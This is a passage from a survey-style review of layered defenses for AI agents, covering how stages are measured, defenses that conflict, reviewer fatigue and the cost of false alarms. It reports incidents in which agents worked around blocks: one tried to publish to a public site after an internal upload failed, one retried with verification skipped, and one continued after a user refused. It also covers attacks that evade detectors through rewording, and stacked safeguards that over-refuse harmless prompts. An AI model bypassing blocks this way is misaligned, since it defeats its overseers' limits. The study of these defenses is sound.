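This method doesn't show how much each component matters in use, because the researchers wrote each suite with its component in mind. A component can be essential against its own suite but face such attacks very rarely in use. A developer who used the method to choose layers would also need to estimate how common each kind of attack is.

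### What "switching off" a layer measures

Most researchers measure a layer's contribution by switching it off and counting the attacks that then get through. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) surveyed 19 layered defenses and found that researchers had measured contributions by removing or isolating components in 16 of them. They argue that this method can give badly wrong results in a cascade, because switching off a stage also changes what happens to the cases that earlier stages send it. The result then reflects both that change and the stage itself.

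Their main example is BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that screens an agent's tool calls. Rules and similarity checks that take little compute handle most inputs, and the gateway sends borderline ones to a neural classifier. If the classifier can't settle a case, the gateway normally blocks it. On a test set of 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, 7,453 reached the classifier.

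Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş first switched the classifier off in three ways:

- They treated its inputs as allowed. A later check blocked 6,767 of them again, and 686 got through. The gateway had let 12 through with the classifier on, so 674 decisions changed.
- They left its inputs unresolved. The gateway blocked most of them by default, but one of its release rules still let some through, and 135 decisions changed.
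- They used the gateway's own fallback for a missing classifier, which treats every borderline input as malicious. Only 12 decisions changed.

The same classifier's apparent contribution varies by a factor of 56 across the three cases. The results depend on how unjudged inputs are treated, just as Yang's depended on how "review" verdicts were treated. Most of the 674 decisions result from losing the rule that blocks unresolved cases. That rule would have stopped those attacks without any classifier.

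They then kept the classifier's place in the cascade but replaced its answers with a constant, a method they call substitution. When the answer was always "malicious", the gateway blocked 12 attacks that the real classifier had released. When it was always "benign", the gateway released 140 attacks that it had blocked with the real classifier. Neither constant changed the decision on any benign input.

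These 152 are the only inputs on which the classifier's answer can make a difference. For every other borderline input, the gateway's release rules lead to a block even if the classifier answers "benign". If A is the set of inputs that a "benign" answer would release, two classifiers in this position can produce different outcomes only on inputs in A. Compared with always answering "malicious", a classifier can gain correct decisions only by releasing legitimate inputs in A, so

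largest possible gain = number of legitimate inputs in A

In BARBICAN that number is zero. Even a perfect classifier could do no better than one that labels everything "malicious", and the actual classifier did slightly worse.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş checked this by putting in Prompt Guard 2, a much stronger classifier. It classified 202 legitimate inputs as benign, but the gateway released none of them, and only 16 decisions changed in total. In the earlier stage that decides which inputs count as borderline, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions, caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. A good model can thus look useless because of its position in the stack, and a developer who judges it by the small gain would drop it when moving it might help.

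Switching a stage off is sometimes a fair test of what it adds. In a second cascade, built from public classifiers, about half the inputs that reached the last stage were attacks and half were legitimate, and the release rule let a "benign" answer take effect on most of them. The last classifier made 972 more correct decisions than always answering "malicious" would have, and 519 more than always answering "benign". Switching it off and replacing its answers with a constant one had effects of similar size.

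The problem grows when the earlier layers work well, because they then pass on almost nothing but attacks. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş moved the borderline range so that at least 97% of the inputs in it were attacks, no classifier could have added more than 80 correct decisions out of 3,000. This resembles the floor effect, except that legitimate inputs to release are what is scarce. The figure of 152 may not carry over to other gateways, because BARBICAN is one system and its developers wrote most of its test prompts. But the gain is limited in any cascade with this structure, and a developer can find the limit by running the test twice, once with the stage working normally and once with its answer fixed at "benign".

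### Stopped attacks and stopped agents

An attack can also fail because the agent does nothing. ASB counts any run in which the agent never calls the attacker's tool as a failed attack, even if it calls no tools at all. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) examined why attack success fell on this benchmark.

One of the tested defenses, instructional prevention, wraps a warning around the user's task. On Mistral-Nemo-12B, it stopped 110 attacks that had succeeded without it. In 76 of them (69%), the agent made no tool call and only described a plan in text. The agent used a tool in 40.8% of all cases, down from 94.6% without the defense. For two other models on which the defense clearly reduced attack success, 35% and 54% of the stopped attacks also ended with a plan in text and no tool call.

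Attack success also fell from 32.8% to 11.9% among the cases in which Mistral-Nemo-12B still acted, so inactivity doesn't explain the whole effect. Some of that fall could come from a change in which cases led the agent to act, but the defense probably also made the agent more resistant. On Qwen3.5-9B, putting delimiters around the task lowered attack success by about eight percentage points, but the agent used tools in only 44.2% of cases, down from 80.8%. When it did act, attacks succeeded about as often as before.

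Technical failures can produce the same false security. In four runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting problem, so none reached a model. ASB still gave each run an attack success rate of 0%. A developer who tested an extra layer on such a configuration would find no gain and might think the first defense had blocked every attack. Bounite and Iklassov recommend recording failed runs as inconclusive and reporting both how often the agent acts and how often attacks succeed when it does.

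Even when the agent keeps working, the gain from a last layer is often no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. In ASB, a random setting in the programming language decides the order in which the agent sees its tools. Changing only that setting moved an undefended agent's attack success rate by up to five points. Sandwiching (repeating the user's request) reduced attack success on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points under one setting and 1.8 under another. To test whether it helped, Bounite and Iklassov ran the agent with and without the defense under each of eight new tool orders. The defense lowered attack success under all eight, by 4.8 points on average.

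## How an added defense can weaken the others

A new layer that interferes with the rest of the stack can let through attacks that the stack used to stop. This is worse than adding a layer that stops no new attacks, which at worst wastes effort. Whether a new layer can interfere this way depends on what it does besides blocking.

### When a veto can't reduce security

When any layer can block an action on its own, an attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, so adding a layer that only blocks can't let through an attack that the existing layers would have stopped. This is true even of a layer that blocks actions at random, although it would disrupt a lot of legitimate work.

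The argument holds only if the new layer cannot approve anything another layer would have blocked, the other layers receive the same inputs as before, and the agent and any human reviewers respond to those inputs as they did before. Many real layers fail at least one of these conditions.

Permission rules can approve actions as well as block them. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. If such a rule applied before the automated check, the most dangerous commands would never reach the check, so Claude Code ignores the broadest rules while the check is on. The check's slower stage can also approve actions that the fast stage flagged, so adding it raised the miss rate.

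A detector can weaken a rewriter in a similar way. Some defenses rewrite every tool result to remove instructions before the agent reads it. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes PromptArmor, which runs the rewriter only if a detector flags the text. This saves computation on clean text, but attacks that the detector misses reach the agent unaltered, even if the rewriter would have removed them.

A defense that only blocks actions still changes what the agent does next, unless the block ends the run. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it. In another example, adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried with a setting that skips verification. A participant interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026)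 had refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. The participant couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

If a layer blocks a harmful action, an agent's attempts to work around the block only reduce its benefit. But if the layer wrongly blocks a harmless action, the workaround can introduce a new danger. A developer can reduce this risk by sending every new attempt through the full stack and capping the number of attempts, as Claude Code does with its limit on denials.

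### Retraining that undoes earlier training

The best measurements of conflict between defenses come from defenses that are trained into the model. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied two defenses to a model, one after the other, and checked whether the second damaged the first. They used six open models with one to eight billion parameters, and two defenses for each of three risks. The safety defenses train a model to refuse harmful requests, the privacy defenses make it forget particular data, and the fairness defenses reduce stereotyping. The researchers followed each defense with each of the four that target a different risk, which gives 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in total.

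They measured the damage as a share of what the earlier defense had achieved:

share of gain lost = (risk after both − risk after the first) / (risk before either − risk after the first)

A value of 1 means the risk has returned to its original level, and a negative value means the later defense reduced the earlier risk further. In 57 of the 144 pairs, the later defense reduced its own target risk but increased the earlier risk. This happened in 30 of the 48 pairs that began with fairness, 18 of the 48 that began with safety and 9 of the 48 that began with privacy.

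The later defense undid less than 5% of the earlier gain in 19 of the 57 conflicts, and at least half of it in ten. The most consistent conflicts came from a form of adversarial training for safety, which trains the model on deliberately disturbed inputs. It weakened the earlier fairness defense in all 12 cases, undoing between 19% and 72% of the gain. Meng and colleagues trained each pair only once, so some of the small conflicts might vanish or reverse in a second run.

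The effect also depended on the order and on the model, as these examples show.

| Model | Earlier defense | Later defense | Effect on the earlier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Safety (DPO) | Privacy (RMU) | Lost 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Privacy (RMU) | Safety (DPO) | Grew by 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Safety (DPO) | Privacy (NPO) | Lost 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Privacy (NPO) | Safety (DPO) | No change |
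| Gemma-7B | Safety (DPO) | Privacy (NPO) | Grew by 31% |

DPO trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. NPO makes it less likely to reproduce the data it should forget, and RMU scrambles its internal representation of that data. Applying NPO last removed most of the safety gain on the smaller Gemma model but improved safety on the larger one. Knowing which risks two defenses address is therefore not enough to predict whether they conflict.

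To look for a cause, Meng and colleagues examined the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, in 11 selected cases. For each risk, they found directions in the activations that separate, for example, harmful requests from harmless ones. They then reset a defended model's activations along those directions to their values before the defense. If the risk rose again, the defense had depended on changing the activations along those directions.

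In all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened, the later defense pushed the activations in the opposite direction from the change the earlier one had made. In the three cases without a loss, it pushed them further in the same direction. But the size of the push was a poor predictor of the size of the loss. On Gemma-2-2B, a push of about 5% of the original change accompanied the 70% loss, while on Qwen2.5-7B, a push larger than the original change accompanied a loss of less than 5%.

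Meng and colleagues found better evidence that the opposing push matters when they added a penalty for such pushes to the later defense's training. In the six conflicts they tried, the later defense no longer weakened the earlier one and kept about 97% or more of its own gain. They had picked cases that already showed a conflict, so the repair may not work as well elsewhere.

A single defense can also raise a risk that it wasn't meant to affect. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, compared 32 defended models with their undefended versions on risks that the defense did not target. Of 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change, and most of those changes were for the worse. In four cases, the researchers also gave a model the same amount of ordinary training without a defense. The other risk did not rise in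 the same way, which suggests that the defense itself contributed to the increase, at least in those cases. Some of the harm appeared only under demanding tests. For example, a model could seem safe when asked directly for private data but leak more under attacks designed to extract it.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tried to predict conflicts without running every combination. They identify two causes: a later defense may overwrite what an earlier one changed, or it may remove a weakness that the earlier one uses on purpose. For example, some developers mark a model as theirs by training it to give a secret response to a hidden trigger, and a later defense that removes hidden triggers also removes the mark.

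Their test asks a short series of questions about two defenses in the order the developer applies them:

1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If so, they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, and are compatible when it changes only a few records or nothing.
2. If they act at different stages, does the earlier one rely on a weakness? If not, they are compatible.
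3. If it does, does the later one protect against that weakness? If so, they conflict, and otherwise they are compatible.

The usual rule of thumb is to combine defenses from different stages. On eight combinations from earlier research, the new test had 90% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on compatible pairs and on conflicting pairs), compared with 40% for the rule of thumb. On 30 combinations that Duddu and colleagues tested themselves, the figures were 86% and 36%.

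All 30 tests used image classifiers, and the questions may be too coarse for language models. Every defense in *Defenses at Odds* changes the model itself after its original training, so the test would probably predict a conflict for all 144 pairs, but only 57 had one. For now, a developer who retrains a language model has to measure the result. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) offer a software library for such measurements. It has mostly covered image and tabular data, but they have extended it to a language model with three billion parameters.

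These studies concern safety, privacy and fairness defenses inside a model. None tested detectors, permission rules or sandboxes around an agent, or measured prompt injection. Their results apply most directly to a model's trained resistance to injection. For example, a developer might train a model to ignore injected instructions, then weaken that resistance by retraining the model to forget a customer's data. Retraining could similarly weaken a detector or judge that is itself a language model. It can't change what a sandbox permits, but it can change how often the agent tries something the sandbox has to block. The results are a good reason to repeat the injection tests after every model update. They don't show how often adding a detector, permission rule or sandbox would weaken the ones already in place.

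### Text that changes before a detector reads it

Defenses around the model can interfere with each other when one changes the text that another checks. For example, a summarizer might reword a blunt hidden command as a polite sentence, and a detector that looks for typical attack wording would then miss it. The detector might have caught the command in the original page.

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this risk. Its defense puts checks at six points in a system of cooperating models, including the user's input, tool results and stored memory. Each check scores every sentence for similarity to 20 known attack phrases. It blocks text that scores 0.60 or more, compresses text that scores from 0.42 up to 0.60 by keeping only the first two sentences, and passes text below 0.42 unchanged.

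Compression worked on tool results in every tested case, but not on user input. Only 77% of compressed inputs were safe with GPT-5, 51% with Qwen3-4B and 41% with Llama-3.1-8B, because the shortened text sometimes still contained the malicious instruction. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues suggest that the input check should perhaps only block input, not compress it, but they did not test this.

These figures show that compression often fails to protect the agent, but not that it lowers security, since the uncompressed text would have contained the instruction too. Compression would lower security only if a later layer needed the discarded sentences to recognize the attack, or if the shortened text made the agent more likely to obey the instruction. ChannelGuard's tests didn't distinguish between these possibilities.

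In one result, a longer list of attack phrases does seem to have done harm. Two of 30 attacks on GPT-5 succeeded with five phrases on the list, three with 20, and five with 50. A longer list can't lower a text's similarity score, so if the check only blocked text, adding phrases could not have made it easier for the same text to get through. Compression could explain the rise, but so could chance, since GPT-5's behavior can vary between runs. The rise didn't appear on the other two models.

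Tests with reworded attacks suggest that putting a summarizer in front of a detector can weaken the detector. When attackers rephrased their instructions, they succeeded against GPT-5 in 20 of 30 cases with or without ChannelGuard, and ChannelGuard barely helped the other two models. A summarizer also rephrases text, so a detector that depends on wording should read the original. As long as the detector does this and can still block based on what it finds, adding the summarizer doesn't affect its decision.

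Passing work between agents can also make an unauthorized task look authorized to a later check. In Claude Code, an agent can delegate part of a job to a second agent, which receives its instructions where a user's request would normally go. Even a task the first agent had invented would therefore appear fully authorized to a check on the second agent. Anthropic also runs its judge at the moment of delegation, when the judge can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

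Giving a judge more to read can make it less effective. When Anthropic let the judge also read the agent's messages and the tool results, the judge became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Some interference is easier to notice because it breaks something. For example, the first version of the memory stack in *The Price of Safety* cut one defense off from the store it needed.

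### Reviewers who stop reading

A layer that requires human approval uses up the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guards for a coding agent. One requests approval five times, and the reviewer reads each request carefully. The other requests approval hundreds of times for routine actions, so the reviewer is approving requests out of habit by the time a malicious action arrives. The second guard may therefore stop fewer attacks even though it escalates more actions.

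In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check blocked the same share throughout. Testers with long sessions may have differed from the others, so the number of prompts might not explain the whole drop.

The figures still allow a rough estimate of when an extra layer would weaken the stack. Suppose an action runs unless some layer escalates it and a reviewer then rejects it. If the layers escalate a share e of dangerous actions and the reviewer rejects a share c of those, the stack stops a share e × c of all dangerous actions. If a new layer generates enough prompts to lower c from 17% to 5%, it has to raise e by a factor of 17/5, or 3.4, for the stack to stop as many dangerous actions as before. That is impossible if the stack already escalates more than 29% of dangerous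 actions, because e can't exceed 100%. A new layer that blocks actions without asking a reviewer avoids this problem.

Reviews of code written by AI agents show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from Devin, another coding agent. Approval could also rise because the code improves or because reviewers learn when to trust it. The researchers favor habituation because reviewers also put less effort into their comments. But 35% of the reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five points became stricter.

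Users can also respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions ran under automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, warns that commercial agents' reliance on user approval creates the same risk.

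Fewer prompts don't always make reviewers more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach, after adjustment.

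Actions that ran automatically under "allow" rules explain only a small part of the gap. They made up 15 of the 245 cases of overreach in that group, or about six percentage points. The participants approved most of the rest themselves, accepting 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged everything. Those two rates aren't fully comparable, because anyone who had written a "never" rule didn't see the actions it blocked. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already been careful enough. A third group, for whom a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically, accepted 46.1% of the overreach, so fewer prompts didn't help there either. But the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to show much about fatigue over a working day.

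A prompt's content may matter as much as its frequency. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds the attachment from raw invoice rows. The final request names an approved recipient and an ordinary file, so nothing in it looks wrong.

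With a conventional prompt, reviewers approved 55% of the unsafe requests, although they made only 12 decisions each and were unlikely to be fatigued. When the prompt restated the user's limits and explained what the action would do in light of the earlier steps, they approved 24.2%. They approved 32.5% when a plain log listed the same facts in time order, but the study was too small to show that the layout caused the difference between these two rates. The fuller prompt also doubled the typical decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds, and reviewers found it more demanding. No reviewer had to answer a hundred such prompts, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last as the extra effort accumulated.

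## What added layers cost in legitimate work

Defenses add reading time for users, and any layer that can block an action will sometimes block a legitimate one. The total number of legitimate actions blocked depends on how often each layer does this and on whether the layers block the same ones.

### How false alarms combine

Suppose layer i wrongly blocks a share fᵢ of legitimate actions. An action goes ahead only if every layer passes it. If the layers' mistakes are independent, the chance of that is the product of their separate chances of passing it, so

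combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

If the layers' mistakes are related, the combined rate can be anywhere from the largest fᵢ to the sum of all the fᵢ. It can't be lower than the largest fᵢ because the stack blocks everything its noisiest layer blocks. It reaches the sum when no two layers flag the same legitimate action.

Five independent layers that each block 2% of legitimate actions together block 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The total could range from 2%, if all five block the same actions, to 10%, if no two block the same action, so independence is close to the worst case. This holds whenever the rates are low, because independent layers then rarely block the same action.

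Most agent tasks take many actions, and one wrong block is enough to interrupt a task. If a stack blocks a share F of legitimate actions, it interrupts 1 − (1 − F)²⁰ of tasks that take 20 actions.

| Layers, each with a 2% false-alarm rate | Actions wrongly blocked | 20-action tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2% | 33% |
| Five that always flag the same actions | 2% | 33% |
| Five that err independently | 9.6% | 87% |
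| Five that never flag the same action | 10% | 88% |

Five independent layers would together interrupt no more than 10% of these tasks only if each wrongly blocked at most about one action in 950, or about 0.1%. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's judge, which is nearly four times that limit.

The calculation assumes that mistakes on different actions are independent. In practice, a layer that misjudges a particular tool is likely to misjudge it every time, so its false alarms cluster in fewer tasks.

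### Why overlap helps users and hurts security

For two layers, the combined false-alarm rate is f₁ + f₂ minus the share of legitimate actions that both block. For given f₁ and f₂, more overlap in false alarms therefore means fewer legitimate actions are blocked in total. Overlap in misses, however, lets more attacks through, because an attack gets through only when both layers miss it.

The next table applies the joint-miss formula to both kinds of error, for two layers that each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly block 5% of legitimate actions.

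| Correlation between the layers' errors | Attacks that get through | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.75% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |

The best pair of layers would miss different attacks but raise the same false alarms. Such a pair is possible because the correlation between misses is separate from the correlation between false alarms, but it may be hard to find. When two layers miss different attacks because they work differently, they are also likely to raise false alarms on different legitimate actions. Alotaibi and Ahmed say of their jailbreak safeguards that the more one differs from the rest, the more harmless requests it refuses that the others would have let through.

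### Refusals that no single layer makes

Alotaibi and Ahmed also counted how many harmless requests their seven safeguards refused, first one at a time and then combined around Vicuna-7B. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the benchmark's harmful ones, and 400 from OR-Bench, a prompt set for measuring excessive refusals. A prompt counted as refused if a safeguard blocked it or the model declined to answer.

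| Safeguards running | Counterpart prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Text filter or character check | 8% | 16% |
| Early probe | 15% | 17% |
| Aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, counting every prompt that any member refuses alone | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, if members refused independently | 81% | 97% |
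| All seven, measured together | 83% | 99.5% |

The separate tests predict that the stack will refuse 60% of the counterpart prompts. If the members' refusals were independent, it would refuse 81%, so their refusals overlap. Much of that overlap comes from the model. Vicuna refuses 8% of the prompts with no safeguards, and those refusals are part of every member's figure, so the 81% counts them seven times. If each member refused that 8% plus a random selection of other prompts, the stack would refuse about 68%, so the safeguards' own mistakes overlap only a little.

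The assembled stack refused 83% of the harmless prompts, including all 60 that at least one member refuses alone and another 23 that no member refuses alone. Simple vetoes could not produce those 23 extra refusals, but the refusal prompt and the aggregator change the model's input instead of vetoing. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the interaction of these two defenses with each other and with the probes, since the changed input also alters the activations the probes use. A plausible example is a harmless prompt that the model answers when told to be careful or when a few characters are scrambled, but refuses when both happen at once.

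The stack without the guard model refused 82% of the counterpart prompts, and adding the guard model raised that to 83%. Adding the guard model to the unprotected model raised refusals by 18 percentage points. The number of refusals a layer adds therefore depends on which layers are already running, as does its effect on attack success. A developer who starts with the guard model and adds the other six layers raises refusals from 26% to 83%, while attack success falls from 3% to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

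These figures are for prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones. They don't measure how often the stack would refuse ordinary requests, such as summarizing an email, and that rate would surely be much lower. The choice of prompts and model can also greatly affect the result. With no safeguards, Llama-2 already refused 50% of the counterpart prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts. With all seven, it refused every prompt in both sets, so its results can't show how the safeguards combine.

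### A stack that rarely fires

*The Price of Safety* found that four defenses for an agent's stored memory did almost no harm to its legitimate work. The agent reads a conversation turn by turn, stores facts from it, and later retrieves ten of those memories to answer each question. Three of the defenses check turns before the agent stores anything. One checks for eight patterns typical of injections, one blocks turns that didn't come from the user, and the third uses a model to judge whether the turn is suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, uses a model to judge each retrieved memory and drops those judged untrustworthy.

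The study used 255 questions and five long, attack-free conversations, each cut to 150 turns. It ran every configuration three times.

| Defense | Share of checks that led to a block | Change in accuracy (95% interval) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 0% | +0.7 points (includes zero) | 0% |
| Source check | 0% | +0.8 points (includes zero) | 0% |
| Suspicious-turn detector | 0.4% | +4.7 points (+0.4 to +9.1) | 1.5% |
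| Reranker | 2.2% | +0.6 points (−2.6 to +3.8) | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 points (+0.1 to +9.4) | 4.5% |

The gains of 4.7 points are probably not real benefits. The detector blocked three turns in each run, but a blocked turn changes which memories the agent extracts afterwards, so the comparison is between different sets of memories. Such differences can be large even when nothing is blocked. In one conversation, accuracy rose by 9.1 points with the source check, which never blocked anything.

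The accuracy figures also understate how much information was lost. The reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. Independent drops at a rate of 2.2% across ten memories would have affected about 20% of questions, so the drops were somewhat clustered. An annotator who didn't know how the agent had answered reviewed 50 of the drops, and the study's author settled four unclear cases. The memory's content justified only two of the 50. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, but the answer changed from correct to wrong in only three of those 26. An agent can often answer a question from the nine remaining memories, but it may have less to fall back on when its action depends on a single stored fact, such as a payment limit.

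With all four defenses running, 8.0% of questions lost a memory, fewer than with the reranker alone. The two configurations had stored different memories, so this isn't good evidence that the other defenses make the reranker less harmful.

For the reranker, the interval makes an accuracy loss of more than about three points unlikely, but the study could easily miss a loss of one or two points. The intervals reflect the choice of questions and only part of the variation between runs. When the study treated the five conversations as its units instead, no result could have reached the usual threshold for significance, because the lowest possible p-value with five conversations is 0.0625. Two of the four defenses never fired, and one of them couldn't have, because the data marked every turn as coming from the user. Of the two active layers, one blocked three turns per run. The stack's small effect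 on legitimate work is what the false-alarm formula predicts for layers with rates near zero, and it isn't evidence that the effect stays small when several layers fire often.

In the first version of the stack, a bug cut the reranker off from the memory store. The reranker crashed on every question, so the problem was obvious, and the reported runs don't contain it. If the reranker had failed silently, even this test would have been misleading, because the measured effect on legitimate work would have come from three defenses instead of four.

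A different error affected an earlier version of the study, which reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The agent with the reranker answered with a different model from the undefended baseline. Changing only the model, with no defense, accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points.

### Guards on what agents do

Blocking an agent's action can be worse than withholding a memory, because the rest of the task may depend on that action. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two guards on a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The agent has 33 tools and a written policy on matters such as refunds and account recovery. Both guards check tool calls that would change something. When they block a call, they return the reason and suggest a permitted next step.

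Tool-Guard is a rule layer whose fixed checks, written from the shop's policy, compare the proposed call with the customer's records. Policy-Guard is an LLM judge that reads the policy, the whole conversation, the proposed call and a checklist for the tool. The researchers tested each guard on 207 legitimate tasks with six models as the agent, for a total of 1,242 runs per guard.

| Legitimate tasks | No guard | Tool-Guard (rules) | Policy-Guard (judge) |
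|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, average of six models | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Runs with at least one block | – | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Unauthorized calls blocked | – | 32 | 52 |
| Authorized calls blocked at first but later approved | – | 0 | 175 |
| Authorized calls never approved | – | 0 | 147 |

Agents completed more legitimate work with the rule layer than without it. It blocked only calls the task didn't authorize, such as paying a valid refund in the wrong form, and its explanation helped the agent correct itself. The improvement came mostly from weaker agents such as GPT-OSS-120B, whose completion rate rose from 87.0% to 93.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, Tool-Guard blocked nothing on legitimate tasks, so the small fall from 94.5% to 93.8% must be ordinary variation between runs.

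The judge reduced attacks by about as much as the rules did, but it stopped far more legitimate work. It never approved 147 authorized calls across 101 runs, and 100 of those runs failed. Failures on legitimate tasks rose from 91 without a guard to 174 with the judge, so these rejected calls are enough to account for the whole increase.

The shop setting gives the rules an advantage in this comparison. The shop's policy specifies exactly which refunds and credits are allowed, and the customer's records contain the approvals, so a programmer can turn the policy into checks. A request such as "deal with whatever is urgent in my inbox" offers much less to check against. The tasks also all come from one shop and cover 17 kinds of situation.

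Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, studied defenses for agents with more varied jobs. From AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they identified 1,432 opportunities for the agent to make a call that the task entitles it to make, including calls in an order that differs from the benchmark's own solution but is equally valid. They checked whether each defense would allow these calls. Separately, they ran an agent on the tasks with and without the defense.

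Besides CaMeL, the tests covered Permission Assistant, Progent and AC4A. In Permission Assistant, a model predicts whether the user would permit a tool call. In Progent, a model writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task and updates it as results arrive. In AC4A, a model writes an access policy once, at the start. The table gives the results when Claude Sonnet 5 made these decisions.

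| Defense | Entitled calls refused | Tasks completed without the defense | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.8% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| Progent | 22.7% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 30.9% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| CaMeL | 41.5% | 86.6% | 64.9% |

The share of refused calls is a poor guide to the number of lost tasks. Progent refused more than twice as many calls the agent was entitled to make as Permission Assistant did, but it caused no overall loss of tasks, while Permission Assistant lowered task completion by 11 points. Sharma and colleagues explain that every refusal counts equally toward the share, but a single refusal makes a task fail if the agent can't work around it. Many of the refused calls were also optional at that moment. For example, an agent that may read two files in either order loses little if the defense insists on one order.

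Progent's result also depends on the setup, since Wang and colleagues found utility below 30% with the same defense. CaMeL's effect on task completion varied too. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the agent and the planner, CaMeL refused almost the same share of entitled calls (41.2%) but lowered task completion by only 4.1 points, from 77.3% to 73.2%. Each of the 97 tasks counts for about one percentage point, so a difference of a few points between defenses doesn't mean much, though a difference of 35 points does.

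The researchers could test Claude Code's automatic check on 316 calls that the agent was entitled to make. It refused four to eight of them, and task completion fell from 92.4% to 89.0%. These calls seem to have been easier than average, because Permission Assistant refused only 5.4% of them.

Sharma and colleagues tested each defense alone, but the false-alarm limits give a range for a stack. Permission Assistant and Progent together, either of which could veto a call, would refuse between 22.7% and 31.5% of the entitled calls, and 29.5% if their refusals were independent. The effect on completed tasks could be anywhere from small to severe, depending on whether the agent needed the steps that the added refusals blocked.

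A defense can also reduce how much work agents complete without blocking any of their actions. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested a dual-model design on teams of coding agents. One model reads the untrusted tool results and passes on a summary, so the model choosing the actions never sees the original text. With this design, the share of software issues the agents resolved fell by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.0). The summaries left out information the agents needed, and this affected every task, whether or not there was an attack. Counting false alarms would have missed the loss, because the defense never blocked an action.

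### What makes a layer cheap or costly

A layer does little harm to legitimate work when that work rarely triggers it. A cap on refunds affects only customers who are owed more than the cap, and removing an unused tool affects nobody. Trained detectors are less predictable because they trigger on a score, and the same score can mean different things on different material. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle probe, set to block about 1% of general instructions, blocked 26% of the harmless counterpart prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts. Each rate fᵢ in the false-alarm formula therefore depends on both the layer and the kind of work, so a developer has to measure it on the agent's own tasks.

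Missing context makes false alarms more likely. In *The Price of Safety*, the suspicious-turn detector and the reranker ran on the same model, but the reranker flagged content more than five times as often. The detector read a whole turn and the speaker's name, while the reranker got a short extracted fact without the question or the original turn. The reranker's prompt also warned that some memories might be planted. The reranker judged a memory each time the agent retrieved it, so it could repeat a mistake, and it dropped each affected memory 2.4 times on average. The paper suggests giving the reranker the question and the original turn, but does not test this. The two defenses' prompts also differed, so missing context may not explain the whole gap.

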